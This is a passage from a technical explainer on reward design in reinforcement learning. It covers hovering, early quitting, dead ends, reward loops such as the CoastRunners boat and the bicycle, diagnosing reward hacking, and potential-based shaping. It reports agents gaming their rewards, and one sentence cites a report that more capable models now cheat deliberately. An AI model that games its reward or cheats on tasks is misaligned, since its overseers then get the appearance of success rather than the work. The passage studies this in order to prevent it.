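A time limit helps less than one might expect. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps left, hovering to the end returns about 35, which is less than a bonus of 50 for entering at once. But a gripper that can track the time can get about 65 by hovering for 49 steps and entering on the last one. Entering at once is best only if the bonus is above 88.

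One remedy is to set the bonus by a rule. In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025) set it to 10 times the maximum number of steps, multiplied by the sum of the positive per-step terms (or by 1, if that sum is less than 1). Under a reasonable assumption about those terms, the bonus is at least ten times everything the agent could collect on the way. For the 50-step gripper the rule gives 500, which is more than enough at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, 500 is less than the 882 needed, so entering late would still give slightly more reward.

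If the success bonus is very large, it accounts for nearly all the variation in the returns once a batch contains a few successes, and the difference between a near miss and a wild miss has little effect. The reward then behaves much like the pass/fail reward that the continuous terms were meant to improve on.

Another remedy is to reward each position only once. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moves between street-level panoramas and starts earning rewards within 200 m of its goal. Each panorama gives a reward only once, and only if the agent is getting closer. The researchers added these conditions so that the agent wouldn't collect rewards around the goal instead of going to it, but a longer route could still earn slightly more than a short one.

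### When ending the episode early pays best

Negative per-step rewards remove the incentive to hover, because every extra step lowers the total reward. But they create a different problem if the episode can end in failure.

Suppose the gripper starts 1 m from the target and earns −d per step. A safety stop also ends the episode if the gripper leaves its workspace, which it can do in one step. Moving to the target at 4 cm per step takes 24 steps and gives an undiscounted return of −12, while leaving the workspace immediately gives about −1. With no success bonus and no penalty for leaving, the best policy is to trigger the safety stop.

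A success bonus can fix this, but the size required again depends on the discount factor. The bonus must exceed about 13 at γ = 0.99 and about 60 at γ = 0.9, because it arrives only at the 24th step and heavier discounting shrinks it. Lowering γ therefore raises the bonus needed to stop the gripper from quitting, although it reduces the bonus needed to stop it from hovering.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for methods that learn rewards or imitate demonstrations, isolates the effect of the reward's sign in a task with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. It should keep alternating if every reward is +1 and end the episode immediately if every reward is −1.

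Knox gives the general rule in the talk *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policies are best, but adding the same number to all rewards can, unless every possible episode from a given state has the same length. Tasks that end on success or failure don't meet that condition.

The sign of a reward also affects what agents learn in real training runs. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared positive, negative and mixed-sign rewards in several small simulated environments. A network learned these rewards from demonstrations, but their sign matters in the same way as in a handwritten formula. With positive rewards, the agents never learned the tasks, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where success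 was the only way to end an episode. In an environment with several possible endings, they led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than mixed-sign rewards.

The right sign therefore depends on what usually ends an episode. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses negative rewards for a landing task, where episodes generally end in success. *HuMBLE* adds a constant positive reward at every step to discourage its humanoid from ending episodes early and to keep the total reward positive.

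### Weights that get in the way of learning

In the hovering and quitting examples, the wrong policy earns the most reward. A badly chosen weight can also keep the agent from finding the intended policy, even when that policy earns the most reward.

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, combined two groups of terms as

reward = (1 − w) · task terms + w · behaviour terms

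The task terms guided a simulated robot arm through jobs such as picking up a cube, while the behaviour terms discouraged jerky movement and wasted effort. At w = 0.25, agents trained on the full reward from the start succeeded 62.1% of the time. The success rate was 97.6% when the researchers trained agents on the task terms alone and then phased in the behaviour terms.

Both groups of agents ended up training on the same reward, so that reward didn't rule out success. More likely, the penalties discouraged the early, clumsy movements an agent needs to discover the task. The weight still mattered when the penalties were phased in, since success also fell under the two-stage method at higher values of w. The experiments used four tasks and three runs per setting.

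Some rewards are much less sensitive to their weights. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated muscle-driven human arms on pointing and tracking tasks. In a reaction task without an effort penalty, distance weights spanning three orders of magnitude gave almost the same results. When the reward included effort, too large an effort weight made the agent fail, and the usable range depended on the effort formula. The paper concludes that a fairly wide range of weights works if the designer follows some basic principles.

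These findings are consistent, because a distance term works with almost any weight when few other terms oppose it. Tuning becomes difficult when terms conflict. For example, a penalty on effort conflicts with a reward for movement, since an agent can always save effort by doing nothing.

### How experts tune, and what goes wrong

Designers mostly find their weights by trial and error. In a survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*).

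A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and settings the designer used. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting* and tested for it in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

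The researchers tried 5,196 sets of four numbers, leaving out some that obviously rewarded the wrong thing. For each set, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of every action in every state. They ranked the reward functions by how much time the agents spent not hungry over all of training. Then they changed one setting, trained everything again and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

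| Settings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Knowing which rewards worked best at one discount factor γ barely helped predict which would work best at another. For example, one function gave +0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on it were not hungry for an average of about 94,000 steps at γ = 0.8 and about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

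Rankings also changed with the algorithm. The researchers ranked 107 reward functions written by human experts under Q-learning and three methods based on neural networks. Correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, with the highest between PPO and A2C, two related policy-gradient methods. For both, the best function was a simple one that gave a reward of 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

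The very low correlations probably overstate the problem a little. With ten runs per function and thousands of functions, many functions with nearly equal scores would swap ranks by chance. Changing γ also changes the task itself, as the hovering example shows, so some of the changes in rank have nothing to do with the learning algorithm. But changing the learning rate leaves the task the same, and the correlation in that comparison was just as low.

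Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Nearly all (97%) added shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward.

More than half of participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one grid layout. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but many failed when they were in opposite corners.

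The researchers checked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several functions and whose final choice worked in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a function that clearly beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant replaced −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1 with −5, 15, 5 and 100, and the score under one of the algorithms fell from about 138,000 to about 1,000. The test is fairly strict because it ignores which algorithm each participant had tuned for.

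The main cause of invalid rewards was that most participants (83%) rated each condition by how good it seemed, without working out how the rewards would add up. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant who rated conditions this way gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to drink forever, which is the hovering problem again, even though the order of the values looks sensible. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.3 per step for the whole episode, while a trip to the food usually means a walk back at −1 per step once the agent is both hungry and thirsty.

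All of this evidence comes from one small domain with a known measure of success. A research team would also spend longer on a real robot than an hour in a notebook, although the robot's reward usually has more than four numbers.

### Evidence from larger tasks

Setting reward weights by hand can take dozens of adjustments. In Lunar Lander, a simulated craft has to touch down between two flags, and its reward has eight weighted terms. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the weights. The participants watched pairs of landings, with the better one marked by an expert, and saw the return that their current weights gave to each. The five who had only this information adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. The other six also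 saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices. They made about 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time. The groups were tiny, with standard errors of around 20 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, studied how reward weights interact with *hyperparameters*, the settings of the training algorithm. On Lunar Lander, they tried every combination of 100 values of a weight and 100 values of a hyperparameter, with ten training runs for each. The best weight for distance changed a lot with the hyperparameters. The best weight for speed changed less, and the best weight for tilt hardly changed and was usually near zero.

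They then let a search program tune the weights, the hyperparameters or both on harder tasks. These are the median scores with SAC, a widely used algorithm for continuous control:

| Task | Defaults | Weights only | Hyperparameters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (distance walked) | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe (dirt removed, maximum 142) | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Tuning the reward weights mattered more than tuning the hyperparameters for the humanoid, but the reverse was true for the wiping arm, so a designer couldn't have known in advance which to tune first. On a simpler four-legged walker, tuning both was no better than tuning the hyperparameters alone. The searches used as much computation as 80 full training runs, and the one for the wiping task took about 120 hours.

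### When a benchmark changes its rewards

Sensitivity to the reward also affects comparisons between algorithms. Researchers use Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, to test whether one agent can learn many skills. Its developers replaced the original reward functions (V1) with new ones (V2) without clearly documenting the change. On one task, the V1 reward peaks at about 1,200 per step, while V2 rewards stay between 0 and 10 on every task. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributed a difference in its baseline results to the rewritten rewards.

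In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) ran the same algorithms on both versions. The table gives the success rates (in percent) on ten tasks, alongside previously published figures.

| Algorithm | Earlier publication | V1 rewards | V2 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the earlier publication, MOORE leads Soft Modularization by 17 points. That lead disappears when both algorithms train on the same version of the rewards, whichever version is used. The published figure for Soft Modularization matches its result with the V1 rewards, so the lead seems to have come mostly from the change of reward.

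All three algorithms did better on V2. McLean and colleagues think this is because V2 keeps rewards on a similar scale across tasks. These algorithms train a network to predict returns, and in a related algorithm, that network's prediction error was much lower under V2. The two versions also differ in structure, so scale may not fully explain the improvement.

### What normalization solves and what it leaves

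Training software can normalize advantages, as GRPO does, or divide rewards by a running estimate of how much the returns vary. Either method works well when the reward's overall scale is too large or too small.

Meta-World provides some evidence for this. MAML, an algorithm that learns to adapt quickly to new tasks, performed about equally well on V1 and V2. McLean and colleagues explain that its advantages stay small whatever the size of the rewards, because the training method refits its estimate of average returns to each new batch. A second algorithm, RL², used the same kind of estimate but did much worse on V1. RL² also feeds past rewards into the policy, without rescaling them.

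Dividing all the reward terms by a common factor doesn't change their proportions. If normalization divides every gripper reward by 10, the reward for hovering falls from 0.88 to 0.088 per step, and the bonus has to exceed 8.8 instead of 88. At γ = 0.99, the bonus must still be more than 100 times the per-step reward for hovering. The designer also still has to choose the width of the bell, the weight on effort and the sign of the per-step reward.

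Other kinds of rescaling can change the task. Suppose the software subtracts the average reward, and the average so far is 0.5 per step. Hovering now gives a reward of 0.38 per step, so a bonus of 38 is enough. But a step far from the target now gives about −0.5 instead of 0, so the gripper can lose less reward by ending the episode early. These incentives change as the average shifts during training. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 is worse here, because it cuts a bonus of 100 to 1, barely more than the reward for one step of hovering.

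A constant can also make training worse without changing which behaviour is best. Turcato and colleagues trained a point to move to the centre of a plane, with a reward of −d plus a fixed bonus b at every step. Training went well with b = 1 and much worse with b = 10. They attribute this to the reward varying little relative to its size. The bonus doesn't change the differences between positions, but a network that predicts returns has to capture those differences within much larger totals.

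Normalization may also make performance more sensitive to other settings. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested several ways to normalize advantages in PPO. All of them improved performance but also made it depend more on careful hyperparameter tuning. For two of them, sensitivity rose by more than performance did.

The choice of scaling factor can matter as much as any weight. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce reusable solvers for optimization problems, and divided part of the reward by an estimate of its largest possible value. Replacing only that estimate with another plausible one lowered the average pass rate from 97.8% to 70.4%. Of the three runs with the new estimate, one still reached 98.5% while the other two ended below 58%, so a designer who tried only one run might have missed the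 problem.

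## How distance and progress rewards mislead an agent

A distance reward can mislead an agent even with a good width and sensible weights. Straight-line distance ignores walls, so the reward can peak in a dead end. A bonus for moving closer, with no matching penalty for moving away, rewards the agent for going back and forth.

### Dead ends

The grid below has a wall between the start and the goal, which is in the bottom right corner. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each open square shows the straight-line distance to the goal, followed in brackets by the number of moves along the shortest open route.

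| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 (7) | 4.5 (6) | 3.6 (5) | 2.8 (4) | 2.2 (3) | 2.0 (2) |
| 2 | 5.1 (8) | 4.1 (7) | wall | wall | 1.4 (2) | 1.0 (1) |
| 3 | start, 5.0 (9) | 4.0 (8) | 3.0 (9) | wall | 1.0 (1) | goal |

Under the reward −d, an agent that starts at A3 raises its score from −5 to −3 by moving right to C3, a dead end. To get out, it must go back through B3 and up to B1, where the score is −4.5. It has to make five moves (left, up, up, right, right) before it is closer to the goal than it was at C3. Along the shortest route, C3 is nine moves from the goal, the same as the start.

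An agent that moves at random from C3 makes those five moves in a row once in 1,024 tries. Training makes the escape rarer, because getting only part of the way out scores worse than staying. Once the policy gives each of the five moves a probability of 2%, the sequence occurs about three times in a billion tries. C3 is a *local optimum*, a point where every small change lowers the score although a better score exists elsewhere.

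In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) showed a distance reward failing in two simulated mazes. An attempt earned 1 if it ended at the goal and −d otherwise, where d is the final distance to the goal, so no other final position could score as well as the goal. In the first maze, the agent knew its own coordinates and the goal's but couldn't see the walls. It learned to exploit a corridor at the top of the maze and didn't reach the goal in any of five runs. In the second, a four-legged robot had to walk around a U-shaped wall, and the distance reward failed there too. A success-only reward combined with a bonus for surprising experiences did slightly better, with the robot finding the goal in two of five runs.

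The same trap can appear without walls. In another of their tasks, the agent moved around a 13 × 13 grid of pixels and had to switch on the ones in a target pattern. The distance was the number of wrong pixels. Early in training, switching a pixel at random usually made a correct one wrong, so the agent learned never to switch any. It gave up the necessary action before learning where to use it, even though no step towards the solution would have lowered its score. When the researchers used a similar reward for a building task in the video game Minecraft, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 attempts.

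Their remedy, *Sibling Rivalry*, runs attempts in pairs with the same start and goal. An attempt that misses the goal earns

min(0, −(distance to the goal) + (distance to where the other attempt ended))

If both attempts end in C3 of the grid above, each earns −3. If one ends in B1 instead, it earns about −2.2, so leaving the dead end scores better than joining the other attempt there. The attempt still in C3 would earn even more, about −0.8, because it is nearer the goal. The method therefore leaves the closer attempt out of the update unless it reached the goal or ended near the other one. When one attempt reaches the goal, the two distances in the other's score cancel and it earns 0, so the reward turns into the success-only reward as the policy improves.

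With Sibling Rivalry, the agent found the goal in all five runs in both mazes, and it also learned the pixel and building tasks. The designer still has to set the distance threshold for "near the other one". In the first maze, a threshold that was too low made the agent explore too much, and one too high left it in the top corridor again. In the longest U-shaped mazes, success depended on choosing the threshold carefully.

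### Measuring distance along the route

A more direct remedy is to replace the straight-line distance with the shortest-path distance, the number in brackets in the grid. Moving from B3 into the dead end then lowers the score from −8 to −9, while moving up raises it to −7. Every open square except the goal has at least one neighbour that is a step closer to the goal, so the score no longer has this kind of dead end. Dijkstra's algorithm computes these distances by starting at the goal and working outwards.

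Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a simulated drone that steers using a depth camera. At each step, the drone earned a reward for its progress along a precomputed map of shortest-path distances. It needed the map only during training, to calculate the reward. The researchers then tested it in eight new scenes full of poles, frames and leaning cylinders, with 50 flights per scene. These are the success rates, in percent, for the two distance measures:

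| Target speed | Straight-line distance | Shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 51.75 | 62.25 |
| 5 m/s | 35.00 | 67.75 |
| 7 m/s | 21.25 | 56.25 |
| 9 m/s | 0 | 43.75 |

The shortest-path reward performed best at every speed, by the widest margin at 9 m/s. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the straight-line distance reward, which they say is short-sighted and leads drones into U-shaped obstacles. Dead ends may not explain the whole difference, because a fast drone could crash into a wall that would only trap a slow one, and the success rates don't distinguish drones that crashed from those that got stuck.

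The shortest-path reward didn't fully prevent trapping either. Drones trained on it did slightly worse at 3 m/s than at 5 m/s, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because slower drones spend longer near obstacles that can trap them. In flight, the policy relies only on its camera and a short memory, so it can still enter a dead end that the map would have shown.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) cites maze experiments from 2024 in which Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt also got better results with shortest-path distance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found the same in one of two tasks in their own grid experiments. They also object, fairly, that Trott and colleagues mostly gave the distance reward only at the end of an attempt, so its timing may have contributed to the failure in the older maze experiments. The drone comparison is less open to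 this objection because it changed only the distance measure in the reward.

Shortest-path distance requires a map of every training scene, which is easy to get in a simulator and harder to get for a real robot. The map also has to reflect what the whole robot can do. A gripper might fit through a gap in a shelf when the arm behind it can't, and then the "shortest path" leads to another dead end.

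### Loops that pay

Designers often reward progress instead of closeness. Suppose the gripper earns 1 for every metre it moves towards the target and nothing for moving away:

reward = max(0, distance before − distance after)

The whole 1 m approach earns a reward of 1. If the gripper backs off by 10 cm and returns, it loses no reward for the retreat and earns 0.1 for the return. Ten of these cycles earn as much as the whole approach, and the gripper can repeat the cycle until the episode ends.

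Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the general rule that one trip around any path that returns to its start earns half of the total change in distance, because the agent must move closer by as much as it moves away. The gripper's 10 cm cycle changes the distance by 20 cm in total, so it earns 0.1.

The length of the cycle hardly affects the average reward. A gripper that moves 2 cm per step and spends half its steps approaching earns an average of 0.01 per step, whether it swings back and forth by 10 cm or by 2 cm. A loop that earns reward could therefore look like a slight tremble.

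Discounting limits the return from the loop, but the limit can be high. Cycling forever yields a return of about 1 at γ = 0.99 and about 10 at γ = 0.999. If success ends the episode, the success bonus has to exceed this return, as well as the return from hovering.

The obvious repair is to charge for retreating at the same rate:

reward = distance before − distance after

The agent now loses 0.1 reward for retreating 10 cm and gains 0.1 for returning, so the cycle gives no net reward, apart from a small effect of discounting that potential-based shaping corrects for exactly.

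Limiting the reward per step can bring the loop back. Suppose the designer keeps each step's reward between −0.02 and 0.02 to stabilize training. A gripper that can jerk back 10 cm in a single step loses only 0.02, then earns 0.1 by returning in five steps of 2 cm, for a net gain of 0.08 per cycle. The drone's progress reward has a similar limit, which does no harm as long as it is larger than the progress a drone can make or lose in one step, about 9 cm at 9 m/s with 100 steps per second.

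### The bicycle and the boat

The best-known example of a loop that earns an agent reward comes from a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance the bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv's Danish article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998) describes an agent that could turn the handlebars and lean, and that learned to balance only from a penalty for falling over. Agents fell about 500 times on average before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

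The agent needed more guidance to ride to the goal, so the researchers also rewarded progress towards it. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) reports that the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect this reward repeatedly.

If the reward is 1 per metre of approach and there is no penalty for retreating, the bicycle can earn reward by riding in circles. When the goal is far away, one lap of a circle with radius R brings the bicycle closer by 2R and then takes it away by the same amount. The lap is 2πR long, so circling earns 1/π, or about 0.32, per metre ridden. Riding straight at the goal earns 1 per metre, but only until the bicycle gets there. Without discounting, circling for a little over 3 km earns more total reward than riding 1,000 m straight to the goal.

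Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20 × 20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and every move right or down earned a bonus of 1. Moves left and up had no penalty. An episode lasted up to 10,000 steps. Over 50 runs, the agent's performance got worse as training went on, because it learned to repeat a cycle of moves that earned bonuses instead of heading for the goal. The direct route takes 38 moves and earns 38 in bonuses, while stepping right and left until time runs out earns 5,000.

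(The paper's own remedy, which converts such bonuses into a safer form during training, turned out to have a flaw. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that it can still change which policy is best.)

A later case of circling comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. The agent turned in a large circle, timing its movements to hit each target as it reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored more than is possible by finishing the course normally. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

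These points come in discrete amounts and don't depend on distance, so the boat's reward isn't continuous. But as with the gripper, the loop works because the agent can earn reward for the same progress more than once. Rewarding each target only once, as the street-navigation agent's designers did with its panoramas, would remove this loop.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, counts the boat among the early, simple exploits and reports that more capable models have since moved on to deliberate cheating.

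### Telling a stuck agent from one that is hacking

An agent in a dead end and an agent in a loop that keeps earning it reward can look much the same, because both get stuck short of the goal. The agent in the dead end has failed to learn the behaviour that earns the most reward. The agent in the loop may have learned exactly that behaviour, in which case the reward is wrong and the agent is reward hacking.

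To tell whether an agent is stuck or hacking its reward, a designer can compare the returns of its observed behaviour and the intended behaviour under the training reward, using the same discount factor and time limit for both. The designer can script the intended behaviour, demonstrate it or, in a small task, work it out by hand. The agent is stuck if the intended behaviour earns more, and it is hacking the reward if the observed behaviour earns more, whether or not an even better exploit exists.

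| Case | Observed behaviour | Intended behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in C3, γ = 0.99 | −300 | −23 | Stuck |
| Staying in C3, γ = 0.7 | −10.0 | −11.6 | Hacking |
| Stepping right and left on the 20 × 20 grid, γ = 0.99 | 50 | 32 | Hacking |
| Circling in the boat race | 20% above the human average | Human average | Hacking |

The first two rows describe the same behaviour under the same formula, −d at every step of an episode with no time limit. At γ = 0.99, leaving the dead end is far better, because the agent then stops being penalized for its distance from the goal. At γ = 0.7, rewards more than a few steps away count for so little that the detour lowers the agent's discounted return. More exploration would not help that agent, because staying in the dead end is the best policy under its reward.

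The agents in Trott and colleagues' mazes were stuck even though the reward ranked the intended behaviour first. Reaching the goal earned 1, and ending anywhere else earned less than 0.

The bicycle example is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. Riding straight at the goal earns about three times as much reward per metre as circling does. At γ = 0.99, riding straight to any goal more than about 40 steps away yields a higher discounted return than circling forever far from it. An agent that circles far from such a goal is therefore stuck in a suboptimal policy, even though circling earns reward. Under an approach-only bonus, the best policy would usually be to ride most of the way and then circle near the goal, unless the reward for arriving is large enough to make finishing better.

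The remedy depends on whether the agent is stuck or hacking the reward. A stuck agent may need better exploration, a distance measure that accounts for walls, or practice from starting points closer to the goal. When the agent is hacking the reward, better exploration and longer training tend to worsen the problem, as they did on the 20 × 20 grid, and the designer has to change the reward or the discount factor.

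Designers can also make the comparison before training by listing a few lazy or circular behaviours and adding up the reward each would receive. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight simple sanity checks for finding flaws in reward functions and applies them to published rewards for self-driving cars.

The comparison depends on a good example of the intended behaviour. A clumsy demonstration may earn less than a stuck agent, making the agent appear to be hacking the reward. If the intended behaviour earns more, this rules out hacking only for the behaviour it was compared with. An agent that escapes a dead end may later find a loop that keeps earning reward.

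## What potential-based shaping guarantees and what it leaves open

Hovering beside the target, quitting early and riding in circles have a common cause: the agent earns more by avoiding the task than by doing it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of extra reward that can't create this incentive. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, to say how promising it is. For the gripper, a natural choice is Φ = −d. A move from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the task's own reward,

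F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F never changes which policies are best, whatever potentials the designer picks and however the environment works. (According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.)

### Why the best policy stays the same

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted total of the shaping rewards is

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

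where t runs from 0 to T − 1. Arriving at a state adds its potential, and leaving it subtracts the same potential with the same discount. Everything in between cancels, so only the first and last states matter.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the gripper moves from 1 m to 0.5 m and then to 0.2 m from the target. The first move earns 0.9 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0.55. The second earns 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.5 = 0.32, which is worth 0.288 after discounting, so the total is 0.838. The formula gives the same total, 0.81 × (−0.2) + 1 = 0.838.

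The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other term, γᵀΦ(s_T), goes to zero in a task that never ends if the potentials are bounded. In a task that does end, the designer removes it by setting the potential of the final state to zero. Every policy's expected return then shifts by the same amount.

Potential-based shaping therefore keeps all policies in the same order, including the bad ones. Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. The unchanged order also means that the shaped reward and the task's own reward are not a hackable pair, which makes potential-based shaping one of the rare exceptions in the theorem by Skalse and colleagues.

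When the gripper that hovered just outside its 5 cm zone received the bell-shaped reward (σ = 0.1 m) at every step, the success bonus had to exceed 88 at γ = 0.99 to make entering the better choice. With the same bell as a potential, any positive bonus is enough. Φ is 0.88 just outside the zone, so each step of hovering gives a shaping reward of −0.0088, and hovering forever gives a discounted total of −0.88. Entering the zone ends the episode and also gives −0.88, but it adds the bonus.

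The value of this guarantee depends on the task reward. If −d is the entire reward, there is no separate task reward to preserve. If the task reward is flawed, as in the boat race, shaping preserves the flaw, and circling in the lagoon would remain just as rewarding.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to worse policies unless the designer can assume more about the task.

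If an added reward is not potential-based, some pair of routes from the same starting state must earn different totals from it, say 0.2 more for route A than for route B. If the agent can choose between them in a task whose own reward favours B by 0.1, the added reward makes it choose A instead. A designer can therefore call the added reward safe only after ruling out such a task.

The original converse allows the environment to work in any way, including teleporting the agent across a grid. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed that knowing certain moves are impossible doesn't help the designer much. They proved that the potential-based form is still the only safe one, as long as different actions can lead to different next states wherever more than one next state is possible. Their result still requires the shaping to be safe for every possible task reward.

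For one known task, many other rewards are safe. For example, a success bonus above 88 fixes the hovering gripper without any potentials. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also reviews methods that make an arbitrary bonus safe, for instance by subtracting every bonus in full before the episode ends. Potential-based shaping is therefore necessary only for a guarantee that holds regardless of the task.

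### A head start that fades

The theorem compares policies by their returns. It doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds a good one, and Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made clear what shaping does for learning. Take two agents that use Q-learning, and write Q(s, a) for an agent's estimate of the value of action a in state s. One agent receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but all its estimates for state s start out higher by Φ(s). After each step, an agent changes its estimate in proportion to an error. For the shaped agent the error is

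r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

and for the other agent it is

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

where r is the task reward and max takes the best action in the next state. These are the same expression, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action. Given the same experiences, both agents therefore make identical changes. They also choose actions in the same way under most common rules, which depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state.

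Potential-based shaping in effect gives the agent starting estimates of return, which training gradually replaces. The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state, because the agent then starts with correct estimates. But a designer who knew those returns would have little need to train an agent. Wiewiora warns that when the starting estimates are too low, the time to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

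Potential-based shaping doesn't change the exact policy gradient, so it can't enlarge a gradient that is nearly zero under a success-only reward. Shaping lowers the value of a state s, and of every action in that state, by Φ(s). The advantage is the action's value minus the state's value, so it stays the same, and so does the gradient.

Shaping can still help because real algorithms estimate the advantage, usually with a second network (the critic) that predicts returns. Suppose an untrained critic predicts 0 everywhere, and the gripper is 1 m from the target with γ = 0.99. The one-step advantage estimate is then 0.03 for moving 2 cm closer and 0.01 for standing still, so the update favours moving. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the potentials cancel out of this estimate once the critic has learned the shaped values. Only the task reward is then left, so shaping no longer helps.

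Potential-based shaping may not help an algorithm that only compares the discounted totals of whole episodes. If the final potential is zero, four failed attempts that start 1 m from the target and end 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 m away all collect a shaping total of exactly 1, so subtracting the average leaves zero for each. The plain reward −d would have given them different totals.

The potential can change during training, which is useful if the designer's guesses improve. Bahrpeyma gives a condition, due to Devlin and Kudenko, that each step must subtract the old state's potential as it was when the agent left and add the new state's potential as it is when the agent arrives. Algorithms that reuse stored experience can easily break this rule. If they update a stored step's arrival potential but not its departure potential, the terms no longer cancel.

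### Earning reward by standing still

With Φ = −d and γ = 0.99, a gripper that stays 1 m from its target earns

0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = +0.01

at every step. It even earns something for retreating, as long as it retreats by less than about 1 cm. A robot that acts 100 times per second could back away at nearly 1 m/s and still collect a small positive reward.

The agent can collect shaping reward by waiting, much as it could with the loops in the previous section, but it gains nothing overall. A gripper that starts 1 m from the target collects a total shaping reward of 1 by reaching it. If the gripper first waits for 100 steps, it collects 0.63 while waiting and only 0.37 for the approach, which is discounted because it comes later, so the total is still 1. The task's own reward favors reaching the target sooner, because discounting makes that reward smaller the longer the gripper waits.

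The cancellation requires summing rewards over the whole episode with the right discount. Many algorithms instead estimate an action's value from the next few rewards plus a critic's prediction. If the critic is poor, then long before reaching the target, the agent may learn that standing still earns reward. The undiscounted totals that training software often reports are also misleading, because a hundred steps of waiting add about 1. An episode with a long wait can therefore appear twice as good as one without.

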